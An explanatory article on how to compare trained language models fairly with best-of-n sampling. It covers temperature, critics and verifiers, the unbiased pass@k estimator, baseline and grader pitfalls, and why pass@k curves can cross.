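# Comparing trained models with best-of-n sampling: attempts, selection and feedback

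## Trained models, repeated attempts and critics

Best-of-n sampling gets better answers from a language model without changing the model. A program draws n answers to the same problem, a critic scores each one, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Training, the other common method, changes the model's weights so that a single answer is more likely to be good. In *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction among methods for improving a model already in use, between those that change the model's state and those, such as repeated sampling, that use more computation on the problem at hand and typically leave the model unchanged.

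Developers often report the benefit of training as the difference between a model's test scores before and after, with one answer per problem in each test. This fairly measures the gain for a user who will ask only once, but it doesn't show how the model before training would have scored with several attempts and a critic to choose among them.

### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. From the text so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around it draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product:

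P(answer) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives this factorisation as the basis of most modern language models. When a model is tested, two runs on the same problem can therefore diverge at any token, and everything after that point depends on which token was chosen. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) observed that the models of the time could not correct their own errors in grade-school mathematics, so a solution that went wrong quickly became unrecoverable. A new attempt could avoid the bad step.

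An attempt is one complete answer, or one complete run at a longer task. The key number for repeated attempts is the chance that a single attempt is correct, which is the sum of the probabilities of all answers the final judge would accept. A model with a small chance per attempt fails most of the time but occasionally succeeds.

Temperature controls how much the attempts vary. At temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to one. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 they become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, and at temperature 2 about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches one. A second attempt at temperature 0 should therefore repeat the first, so sampling again has no benefit.

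The best temperature for one attempt is therefore seldom the best for many. Cobbe and colleagues found by experiment that temperature 0 worked best when the model had one guess and 0.7 when it had a hundred, and they used those values. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, likewise sampled single summaries at temperature 0 and sets of candidates at 0.7. A model's chance of success per attempt depends on the temperature, so a comparison that fixes one temperature for every purpose may handicap one side.

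### Two ways to train

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning on examples continues this training on a small, chosen set of answers, and each update makes the tokens of those answers a little more probable. The examples may come from people. Cobbe and colleagues, for instance, used about 7,500 school problems with written solutions. The examples may also come from the model itself. In rejection sampling, as Lambert describes it, the developer draws perhaps 10 to 30 attempts per problem, scores them all with a critic, and fine-tunes the model on the top-scoring ones.

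Reinforcement learning uses a score, called the reward, instead of a reference answer. The model makes an attempt, the attempt is scored, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the tokens of high-scoring attempts more probable and those of low-scoring attempts less probable. The cycle then repeats with the adjusted model. Stiennon and colleagues used this method to train models to summarise Reddit posts. They collected 64,832 human judgements on pairs of summaries, trained a separate model to predict those judgements, and then trained the summarising model on a million of its own scored summaries, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. This last stage took about 320 GPU-days for the largest model they trained with reinforcement learning, which had 6.7 billion parameters. Where a task has checkable answers, a program can supply the score instead. Verma (2026), in *Practical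 Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program such as a unit test or an exact-match check.

Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning can both give the model a lot of information about the quality of attempts. In reinforcement learning, every attempt receives a score. In fine-tuning on selected attempts, the score determines which ones become examples, and even a human-written solution has an implicit label, because someone vouched for it. A start model that answers once, with no critic, has had none of this information.

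### The critic and the three steps of best-of-n

A critic is whatever scores attempts without being the final judge. It may be a set of tests, another language model, or the same model asked to assess its own work. Often it is a reward model, which is a language model with an added output that returns a single number for a whole answer. Stiennon and colleagues fitted theirs so that the difference between two summaries' numbers gives the odds that a person prefers one to the other. If the summaries score r₁ and r₂, the predicted probability that a person prefers the first is

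1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

A one-point lead thus corresponds to a preference of about 73%. This figure is a prediction of human judgement based on a limited sample, and the critic can be wrong about any particular answer.

With a critic in hand, best-of-n takes three steps:

1. Sample n attempts at the problem from the model, at a temperature above zero.
2. Score every attempt with the critic.
3. Submit the attempt with the highest score, and discard the rest.

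Only the submitted attempt counts in the test. If the critic ranks a wrong answer above a right one, the right one isn't submitted, so the score is generally lower than pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. Other selection rules include submitting the most common answer.

The name "best-of-N" was in use by 2020, when Stiennon and colleagues described the method in an appendix as a simple alternative to reinforcement learning. They drew between 8 and 512 summaries from a model not yet trained with reinforcement learning and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. They regarded this as a way to get a mildly optimised version of the model without further training. In the same year, Nichols and colleagues used a similar sample-and-rank method for collaborative storytelling, with a ranking learned from human workers' preferences.

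Cobbe and colleagues applied the idea to mathematics a year later, using a critic they called a verifier. Their test set, GSM8K, consists of word problems that take between two and eight steps of elementary arithmetic. They first fine-tuned a model for only two passes over the training problems, because longer fine-tuning made its attempts too similar. They then drew 100 attempts at each training problem and labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, so some solutions that reached the right number by faulty reasoning were labelled correct. They used these labels, about 750,000 of them, to train the verifier to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. At test time the model produced 100 solutions per problem, and the one the verifier scored highest became the answer. *V-STaR* (2024), a later paper on training verifiers, calls this last step best-of-k.

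With the verifier, a model of 6 billion parameters slightly outperformed a fine-tuned model of 175 billion, an improvement that Cobbe and colleagues equated with a thirtyfold increase in size. The larger model had one attempt per problem, at temperature 0, and no verifier. This is good evidence that selecting among many attempts can help a great deal, but weaker evidence about the effect of any single ingredient, since the smaller model had both 100 attempts per problem and a verifier that took substantial compute to train.

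*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), published two months later, compared selection with reinforcement learning more directly. The researchers trained versions of the language model GPT-3 to look up answers in a text-based browser, first by imitating people. They then applied reinforcement learning and best-of-64 sampling separately to the largest of these models, using the same kind of reward model for both. Best-of-64 involved no further training. Human judges preferred the reinforcement-learned model's answers to those of the original imitation-trained model 58% of the time, and preferred the best-of-64 answers to the original model's 68% of the time.

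Both figures are comparisons with the imitator, so they do not measure how often the best-of-64 answers would have beaten the reinforcement-learned ones head to head. They do show that the start model could produce better answers than its single attempts suggested. Nakano and colleagues pointed out that making 64 attempts also used more computation at test time and allowed the model to visit many more websites and judge the findings with hindsight. They also found that carefully tuning the imitator's length of training and sampling temperature alone closed much of the gap they had first seen between it and the reinforcement-learned model.

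Best-of-n has since become a standard baseline for training methods. Lambert adds that the "Pro" tiers of chat products, which apply extra computation to each query, use related techniques.

### Why "untrained" is the wrong word

Calling the model used for best-of-n sampling "untrained" is misleading, because an untrained model is literally one with random weights. It would produce random tokens, and none of its attempts would be worth choosing, however many a critic scored.

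Classical reinforcement learning starts roughly from scratch. In Lambert's textbook illustration, a thermostat at first switches the heater on and off regardless of the room's temperature, and has to learn a sensible rule by trial and error. Reinforcement learning on language models instead starts from a capable pretrained model, and the earlier training usually takes far more compute. For the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, Lambert puts the reinforcement learning at 147,000 GPU-hours, compared with 2.8 million for pretraining its base model.

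A pretrained model can already do a good deal, though sometimes awkwardly. Lambert gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large pretrained model that has not been trained to answer questions. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it supplies the right name and then continues with unrelated fragments of web text. A model with further training gives the name, adds the dates of the presidency and stops.

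The model on the "before" side of these comparisons has often had more than pretraining. Stiennon and colleagues started their reinforcement learning from models that had been pretrained on 200 to 300 billion tokens and then trained to imitate Reddit users' own summaries. Cobbe and colleagues gave two passes of fine-tuning even to the model that generated solutions for their verifier. Nakano and colleagues first had to collect around 6,000 human demonstrations, because a model fresh from pretraining had not learned the browser's commands and could not have used it. If they had tried best-of-64 on plain GPT-3 with the same browser, they would mainly have found that the model could not operate the tool.

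The start model is the model before the training under test, and the trained model is the same model after that training. Both terms depend on which training is being tested. For example, the model that Nakano and colleagues trained by imitation is the start model when the question is what reinforcement learning added, and the trained model when the question is what imitation added to GPT-3. In this context, "untrained" can only sensibly mean "without the training under test".

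### A running example

An invented example illustrates the arithmetic of these comparisons. A test has many problems, half easy and half hard. In a single attempt, the start model has a 0.50 probability of answering each easy problem correctly and a 0.05 probability for each hard one. Training raises the first probability to 0.90 and lowers the second to 0.02.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Whole test, one attempt each |
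|---|---|---|---|
| Start model | 0.50 | 0.05 | 27.5% |
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0.02 | 46.0% |

The scores in the last column are averages over the two halves. The start model scores (0.50 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.275, and the trained model scores (0.90 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.46. With one attempt each, the trained model leads by 18.5 percentage points. How much of that lead is due to training if the start model may also make several attempts and a critic may choose which one it submits?

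## What must be equal before training gets the credit

In the running example, the trained model leads by 18.5 points. Anyone who concludes that training caused a gain of that size relies on five premises:

1. Both models had equally suitable prompts, sampling settings and length limits, and the grader treated their answers alike. If this fails, part of the lead comes from the set-up, and the start model could have had that part without training.
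2. Both models had the same number of attempts at each problem. If the trained model had more, some of its lead is due to the extra draws.
3. The same selection rule turned each model's attempts into one graded answer. If the rules differed, the lead includes the difference between, say, a good reward model and a majority vote.
4. Both sides could use the same feedback. If only the trained model benefited from a critic, the lead reflects the value of the critic's information as well as the value of training on it.
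5. Both sides cost the same. If the trained side cost more, the start model might have closed the gap with the same money, for instance by sampling more.

### Four claims with different requirements

Not every conclusion needs all five premises. The most modest claim, that training gives a better single answer, needs only equal prompts and settings and one attempt each, so there is nothing to select. A company choosing a model for a service that gives one answer per prompt has no reason to care how much feedback went into the training if someone else has already paid for it.

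A second claim is that training makes better use of a fixed budget. The user can use the budget for each question in any way that helps. The two models may get different numbers of attempts, because an attempt by one may use more of the budget than an attempt by the other. If the trained model writes answers three times as long, the start model should get about three attempts for each of the trained model's.

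The claim that training adds a new ability is much stronger, and a single failure by the start model is weak evidence for it. Testing the claim requires giving the start model many attempts and using an oracle to find any correct ones. That is why *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) uses pass@k to probe the limits of a model's ability rather than its practical usefulness.

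Finally, a developer who already has a critic may want to know whether to train with it or use it to select among samples. To show that training makes better use of the critic's feedback, a comparison must use the same critic and equal compute for both methods. The WebGPT experiment used the same critic but not equal compute.

| Claim about training | Prompt and settings | Attempts | Selection rule | Feedback | Cost |
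|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a better single answer | Equal | One each | None | May differ | May differ |
| Makes better use of a fixed budget | Equal | May differ | Equal | Same critic at test time | Equal per question |
| Adds a new ability | Equal | Many for both | Oracle for both | Same oracle | May differ |
| Makes better use of the same feedback | Equal | May differ | May differ | Equal in total | Equal in total |

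### The start model's prompt and settings

All four claims depend on a proper test of the start model. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a May 2025 essay, *Incorrect baseline evaluations call into question recent LLM-RL claims*, that researchers often neglect this. They examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. Most reported a score for the start model well below the one in its developer's release or in a standardised evaluation. In quite a few cases, even the trained model scored below that higher figure.

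One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, had caused some surprise. Its experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an openly available mathematics model with 7 billion parameters, and MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems. In the version that Chandak and colleagues discussed, reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised the score by 28.8 points. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, rewards for wrong answers by 24.6, and rewards for putting any answer in the LaTeX box where graders look for it by 16.4.

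The starting model scored 49.4% in these experiments, but Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 64.3% for the same model on the same test. Using the higher figure reduces every gain by 14.9 points. That leaves about 14 points from rewarding correct answers, 10 from rewarding wrong answers, 6.5 from random rewards and 1.5 from rewarding any boxed answer. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards*, a short review of the paper on these experiments, gives a rougher version of this adjustment.

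However, this subtraction could understate the gains from training, because Chandak and colleagues compared published scores and did not run the trained models again. The better set-up might also have raised the trained models' scores by 15 points, in which case the gains were as large as reported. But if training mainly taught the models what a better set-up supplies, their scores would hardly have changed. Distinguishing these cases requires testing both the original and the trained models in the better set-up.

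Hochlehnert and colleagues did this for three other models trained from Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning. The three scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, 12 to 15 points above the start model. These were different training runs from those in *Spurious Rewards*, but they suggest that reinforcement learning with accurate rewards improves this model's single answers by roughly half the gain measured against the low baseline.

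Qwen's own instruction-tuned version of the model scored 82.9%, higher than all three. Hochlehnert and colleagues took such results as a sign that instruction tuning is still the better method. A comparison of single answers isn't enough to show that, because nobody had equalised the data, feedback or cost of the two kinds of training.

Part of the dispute is about examples in the prompt. Qwen's official scores came from few-shot prompts, which include some worked problems, while the trained models may have been given none. Chandak and colleagues conceded that this comparison was not fully fair, but argued that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training.

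Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on MATH-500 also call for caution because the test had probably leaked into the model's pretraining data. According to the survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026), the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) gave the model 80% of each problem's text. It reached the right answer for 58% of MATH-500, but for none of the problems in a newer competition, AIME 2025.

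A leak of this kind affects both sides of the comparison, because the trained model inherits the start model's pretraining, so it does not necessarily favour either one. But the leak may allow a small change in behaviour to bring out memorised answers, and that gain would not carry over to new problems. The gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025. *Checking the Checkers* treats the cause of those gains as an open question, with three rival explanations: contamination, a bias in the training algorithm and the model's prior strength in mathematics.

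### How the grader finds the answer

A grading program first has to find the answer in the model's text. Lyu (2026), in *Same Answer, New Box*, measured how much this step can contribute to an apparent gain. On one question about a runner's speed, the start model ended with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s", and the trained model put the letter B in a LaTeX box. Both were right, but a program that looked only for a boxed answer marked the start model wrong.

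Lyu ran both models on 500 school science questions and graded the same outputs twice. The gain from reinforcement learning was 30.6 points when the grading program accepted only boxed answers, and 9.8 points when it also accepted answers stated in the text. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models and three multiple-choice tests outside mathematics, accepting both kinds of answer reduced the average gain from 22.5 points to 4.0, so format accounted for 82% of the original gain. With language models reading the responses in place of Lyu's program, the share was 77%.

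Asking for the box in the prompt did not solve the problem. The share was still 79%, because the trained models followed the instruction more often.

These figures do not mean that 82% of published gains are illusory, because Lyu applied some of the grading programs to tests for which their developers don't use them. On free-form mathematics, where both models nearly always put their answers in the box, the programs that read only the box showed almost no format gain. The same was true of a 32-billion-parameter pair trained with another recipe. A researcher who has kept both models' outputs can check for a format gain by grading them again with a second program, which takes almost no extra work.

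### Chance and the choice of settings

Even with a good prompt and a good grader, a model's score changes from one run to the next. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models 20 times each, changing only the random seed, the number the software uses to generate its random draws. The standard deviation of single-attempt accuracy ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. The variation was largest on small tests such as AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition where one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

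Their later results can be used to work out what this does to a comparison. R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model, averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. DeepScaleR, which its developers trained from that model with reinforcement learning, averaged 37.0%, with a standard deviation of 6.6. If a researcher ran each model once, the standard deviation of the difference would be

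√(4.8² + 6.6²) ≈ 8.2 points,

which is about as large as the 8.3-point gain itself. Assuming roughly normal variation, DeepScaleR would come out behind about 15% of the time. With ten runs each, the figure falls to 8.2/√10 ≈ 2.6 points, and the gain is clear. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that DeepScaleR also did better on other tests, and it was the only model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B that they considered robustly improved.

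The score reported for Open-RS3, another model trained from R1-Distill-1.5B, was less reproducible. Its developers reported 46.7% on AIME 2024, but two separate re-evaluations found that this was far too high. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured 29.7%, which was only a point above the start model and not a statistically significant gain. Tu and colleagues measured 30.9%, averaged over 32 single attempts per problem.

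Tu and colleagues re-scored seven trained models in this way, with matched budgets and the same grader and family of prompts. Of the 14 scores they compared, eight were lower than reported and six were higher. They say several widely cited gaps shrink or disappear under such controls. But these results cover only trained models, so they are better evidence that scores depend on the set-up than that any particular gap over a start model is false.

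Tu and colleagues want accuracy plotted against the number of attempts, with the same sampling settings for every model. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who saw scores vary by up to 15% when only the temperature changed, instead recommend tuning the settings separately for each model.

Tuning the sampling settings separately for each model seems fairer than sharing them, provided both models get the same amount of tuning. Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's attempts more alike. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that a higher temperature, or a looser limit on unlikely tokens, offset this and improved pass@k when k was large. A shared temperature that suits the start model could handicap the trained one. A researcher can avoid this by trying the same range of settings for both models on problems not used in the comparison,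 then keeping the best settings for each.

### Models that stop declining

Most tests mark a model wrong when it declines a question or gives no usable answer. A model that declines less often after training can therefore score higher even if it knows no more than before. Tu and colleagues call this "attempt inflation", where "attempt" means giving any answer at all, rather than one of several draws.

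Suppose a start model answers 500 of 1,000 questions and gets 200 of them right. The trained model gets the same 200 right, but it also guesses at the 500 questions the start model left unanswered and gets 50 of them right. Accuracy rises from 20% to 25%, but the number of wrong answers rises from 300 to 750. A user who relies on the answers may well prefer the start model.

To separate the two effects, Tu and colleagues measured accuracy on only the factual questions that both models had answered. They found different patterns in different families of models:

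| Models compared | Unanswered questions | Accuracy on shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct → RL-Reasoning-14B | 1,136 → 103 | 12.5% → 10.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct → RL-Reasoning-32B | 2,492 → 63 | 17.4% → 17.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 → DeepSeek-R1 | 480 → 81 | 27.5% → 34.6% |

The Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning answered far more questions but were no more accurate on the shared ones. DeepSeek-R1 answered more and was also more accurate. Fine-tuning on examples of reasoning, without reinforcement learning, reduced the number of questions Qwen left unanswered by about as much, so the effect isn't unique to reinforcement learning.

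"Unanswered" also includes any response in which the grading program found no answer, so some of the start models' apparent caution may be the formatting problem that Lyu measured. Either way, the fix should be made in the prompt and settings. Both models should receive the same instruction about whether to guess, and the start model might recover part of the gap by guessing when told to.

### Whether a good prompt is a fair baseline

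One objection is that a well-prompted start model has itself received help. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up to *Spurious Rewards*, gives an example. With meaningless filler text around each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did 19.4% better than with Qwen's default prompt. It also did better with the filler than with the prompt that Hochlehnert and colleagues had used. The follow-up reports that the original findings held across several prompts, which counts against the view that one bad prompt explained all of them.

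Few people would think of trying filler text in a prompt. Someone who tests many prompts and keeps the best uses information about which answers were correct, much as a training algorithm does. If they choose the prompt using the test problems, the start model's score will be too high for the same reason that a model trained on those problems would score too high.

Chandak and colleagues avoid most of this objection because they ask only for ordinary measures, such as the right answer format, the recommended temperature, an adequate length limit and a few worked examples. That is a reasonable standard for testing whether training gives a better single answer, since a competent user would take those steps anyway. But even an odd prompt is relevant to the claim that training created a new ability. If filler text alone gets the start model to produce correct solutions, training did not create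 the ability to produce them. And if the question is which model makes better use of the same feedback, any labelled problems used to choose the prompt should count as feedback the start model received.

Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, raise a more basic difficulty. They argue that a model with only pretraining produces likely continuations of text, which are only sometimes correct answers. Good textbooks contain deliberate mistakes followed by explanations of what went wrong, so a pretrained model given a multiple-choice question may continue with a wrong option and then explain why it is wrong. In their view, this output may not be a genuine attempt at the answer. Correctness becomes a fair measure after training to follow instructions, or after reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers.

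If they are right, a before-and-after comparison partly measures a switch from continuing text to answering questions. The switch helps a user who wants one answer, but it is poor evidence of new ability, because the start model's failures may not have been attempts to answer. If so, careful prompting matters more, since worked examples can make a correct answer the most likely continuation. Repeated sampling also helps, because a good critic can discard outputs that were not attempts to answer. The argument applies only to models fresh from pretraining, and many start models, including R1-Distill-1.5B, have already learned to answer questions.

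### Grok 3 and the 64-sample score

In February 2025, a public dispute broke out over a comparison with unequal numbers of attempts. xAI announced its Grok 3 models a week after the AIME 2025 problems were released. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reports that the reasoning version scored 93.3% on these problems at the "highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)". The term "cons@64" means that the model made 64 attempts at each problem and submitted its most common answer.

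An OpenAI employee objected that xAI had set this score beside a single-attempt score for OpenAI's o3-mini (high). Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures:

| Model | One attempt | Majority vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | – |

With one attempt each, o3-mini led Grok 3 by more than nine points. When Grok 3 had 64 attempts and o3-mini had one, Grok 3 led by almost seven. The problem was comparing scores from different numbers of attempts, not concealment, since xAI had disclosed both kinds of score.

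Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that the company was following OpenAI's practice. He had a point about the charts, because OpenAI had used solid bars for single attempts and shading for 64-sample votes when it introduced its o1 models, a detail that Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* describes as commonly missed. OpenAI used the same shading when it launched o3-mini. But as Data Phoenix pointed out, OpenAI had given the extra attempts to the older model, o1, to show that o3-mini could beat it with only one. This made o3-mini's win more convincing. If the winning model had been given the extra attempts instead, the cause of its win would have been unclear.

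The Grok dispute concerned rival companies' models, but the same mismatch occurs in research on training. According to Tu and colleagues, papers repeatedly report pass@k with a large k for the trained model but limit the start model to one or five attempts. How much this matters depends on how quickly each model's score rises with more attempts.

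## How the number of attempts changes the gap

Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt at a problem succeeds, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts does. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All k attempts then fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so for one problem

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) reported this score for Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on public code. They gave three example problems that Codex solved with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005 per attempt. By the formula, ten attempts would raise these chances to almost 1, 0.84 and 0.05, and a hundred would raise the last to 0.39.

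Codex solved 28.8% of the 164 problems in Chen and colleagues' test with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. They point out that pass@k is the score of an oracle that already knows which of the k attempts will pass.

### Estimating pass@k from a sample

Researchers have to estimate pass@k because they don't know p exactly. Drawing k attempts at each problem and counting the problems with at least one success gives a figure that varies a lot from run to run. Chen and colleagues instead drew n = 200 attempts per problem, more than the largest k they reported, and counted the correct ones, c.

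From n attempts one can pick C(n, k) different sets of k, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. A set fails only if all its members come from the n − c wrong attempts, and there are C(n − c, k) sets like that. The share of sets with at least one correct attempt is therefore

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k).

This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the experiment equals the true pass@k. Any set of k attempts picked without looking at the results fails with probability (1 − p)^k, because the attempts are independent. The share of failing sets therefore also averages (1 − p)^k.

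It is tempting to skip all this and put the observed success rate, c/n, into the formula in place of p. The result is too low on average. Take a problem with p = 0.5, whose true pass@2 is 0.75, and suppose a researcher draws four attempts:

| Correct attempts out of 4 | Probability | Estimate from the observed rate | Unbiased estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/16 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 4/16 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
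| 2 | 6/16 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 4/16 | 0.94 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.69 | 0.75 |

With two correct attempts out of four, only one of the six possible pairs contains no correct attempt, so the unbiased estimate is 5/6. Using the observed rate is equivalent to drawing pairs with replacement, so the same wrong attempt can be drawn twice.

The bias shrinks as n grows, but Chen and colleagues found that some remained even when n was more than five times k. If a researcher drew 200 attempts per problem from the trained model and only 20 from the start model, the shortcut would therefore favour the trained model just because it had more attempts.

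### Why the average comes last

The correct pass@k for a test is the average of the pass@k values for its individual problems. In the running example with k = 8, the start model's chance is 99.6% on an easy problem and 33.7% on a hard one, for an average of 66.6%. Averaging the success rates first and putting the result, 27.5%, into the formula would wrongly give 92.4%.

*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on a sample of 128 problems from the MATH test. A single attempt succeeds 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, the model would have a 96% chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts. The measured rates for individual problems put the average chance at only 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of them.

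Averaging first would also hide any change in which model leads, because the model with the higher average would come out ahead at every k. In the running example, the trained model would appear to reach 99.3% at k = 8, when its true score is 57.5%.

### Where the two curves cross

With an oracle choosing among the attempts, the running example goes like this:

| Attempts per problem | Start model | Trained model |
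|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27.5% | 46.0% |
| 2 | 42.4% | 51.5% |
| 3 | 50.9% | 52.9% |
| 4 | 56.1% | 53.9% |
| 8 | 66.6% | 57.5% |
| 30 | 89.3% | 72.7% |
| 100 | 99.7% | 93.4% |

Giving each model a second attempt halves the trained model's lead, and with four attempts each, the start model is ahead. The trained model solves 99% of the easy problems within two attempts, so further attempts help it mainly on the hard ones, where its chance per attempt is 2%, compared with 5% for the start model. The start model's lead peaks at about 16.5 points at around 30 attempts each. It then shrinks because both models have some chance of solving every problem, so both scores approach 100%.

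The crossing comes from the spread of difficulty. For k = 2 there is an exact formula. If m is a model's average chance of success and v is the variance of that chance across problems, then

pass@2 = 1 − (1 − m)² − v.

The variance is 0.051 for the start model and 0.194 for the trained one, so uneven success lowers the start model's score by 5 points and the trained model's by 19. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) derives an upper bound on pass@k from the same two quantities. In its experiments on grade-school mathematics, longer fine-tuning on examples increased the variance, and pass@k fell.

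At k = 8, raising the chance of solving a hard problem in one attempt from 5% to 6% adds 5.4 points to its pass@8, while raising an easy problem from 50% to 51% adds less than a tenth of a point. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) describes each k as emphasizing a different range of problem difficulty. A training method that mostly improves results on easy problems will therefore look good only at small k.

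The effect also appears outside language models and reinforcement learning. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) tested checkpoints of a robot policy during supervised training on 200 demonstrations, running each checkpoint 32 times from each of 500 starting conditions. Late in training, the policy succeeded reliably from more of the conditions but also failed all 32 times from more of them.

Training can produce this spread by concentrating probability on a model's most common answers. For example, training might change the probabilities of a model's three answers to a question from 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10 to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. If the most common answer is right, pass@1 rises by 18 points, but if the rarest is right, pass@10 falls from 65% to about 20%.

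*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) measured this kind of concentration in Qwen3 models, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model gave 522 distinct answers without reasoning and 339 with it. Two wrong answers to the same problem matched 38% of the time without reasoning and 51% with it, and a similar difference remained on problems that both modes got wrong. Althoubi compared two modes of one model, not a model before and after training, so this is only indirect evidence. It does show that a model can become more accurate while its errors become more repetitive.

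A crossing does not prove that there are problems the trained model can never solve. In the running example, it can still solve every hard problem, only less often. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) likewise treats crossings as a sign of how training redistributes success among problems. The curves also don't show which problems became easier or harder to solve. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that reinforcement learning made some previously unsolved problems solvable while the model lost the ability to solve others, and pass@256 showed only the net effect.

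The curves also don't have to cross within a practical number of attempts. Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Codex further on correct, self-contained functions to make Codex-S. Codex-S scored 37.7% with one attempt and 77.5% with a hundred, compared with 28.8% and 70.2% for Codex, so the gap narrowed only from 8.9 points to 7.3.

### One attempt against k, or k against k

Comparing one attempt by the trained model with k attempts by the start model shows how many attempts the start model needs to match the trained model's score. In the running example, the trained model's 46.0% lies between the start model's scores for two and three attempts, so the start model needs a little over two attempts per problem to match it. A developer who already has a reliable checker and is deciding whether to train needs this comparison.

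*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* makes the comparison with k = 256 and calls the difference the "sampling efficiency gap". On its main test set, the gap was between 42.6 and 43.9 points for every training algorithm it tested. A gap that size shows how much a perfect selector could get from the start model, but it isn't evidence that training removed an ability, because only the start model had 256 attempts and an oracle.

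Giving both models k attempts instead shows which is better for someone who can try k times and recognise a success. Some tasks are scored this way. *Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) studies settings in which a model may submit k answers and only the best one counts. If the model draws exactly k attempts and submits them all, it needs no critic, and its expected score is pass@k. If it draws more than k, it has to choose which to submit, and choosing badly can waste the extra attempts.

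The two comparisons can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. With three attempts (k = 3), the start model scores almost five points higher than the trained model with one attempt, but two points lower than the trained model with three.

### How coverage grows

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 attempts per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt (pass@k for a whole test). For Pythia-160M, a tiny model by current standards, coverage of MATH problems rose from 0.27% with one attempt to 57% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct's coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%.

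Extra attempts did not always help. None of the Pythia models solved any problem from CodeContests, a set of programming-competition tasks, in 10,000 attempts.

For most tasks, Brown and colleagues could fit coverage c with the formula

c ≈ exp(a·k^b),

where a and b are constants for a given model and test. The fit was loose in places, most visibly for formal proofs. The pattern is also puzzling, because the chance that k attempts at one problem all fail shrinks exponentially, much faster than the formula implies for the whole test.

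Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the difference to a heavy tail of very hard problems. The failure rate on each problem did fall exponentially. But as k grows, the remaining failures are increasingly on problems the model almost never solves, so the average failure rate falls ever more slowly. If the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, for example, the average failure rate after k attempts is 1/(k + 1), so getting it down to 1% takes 99 attempts. If every problem had a 0.5 chance of success, seven attempts would be enough.

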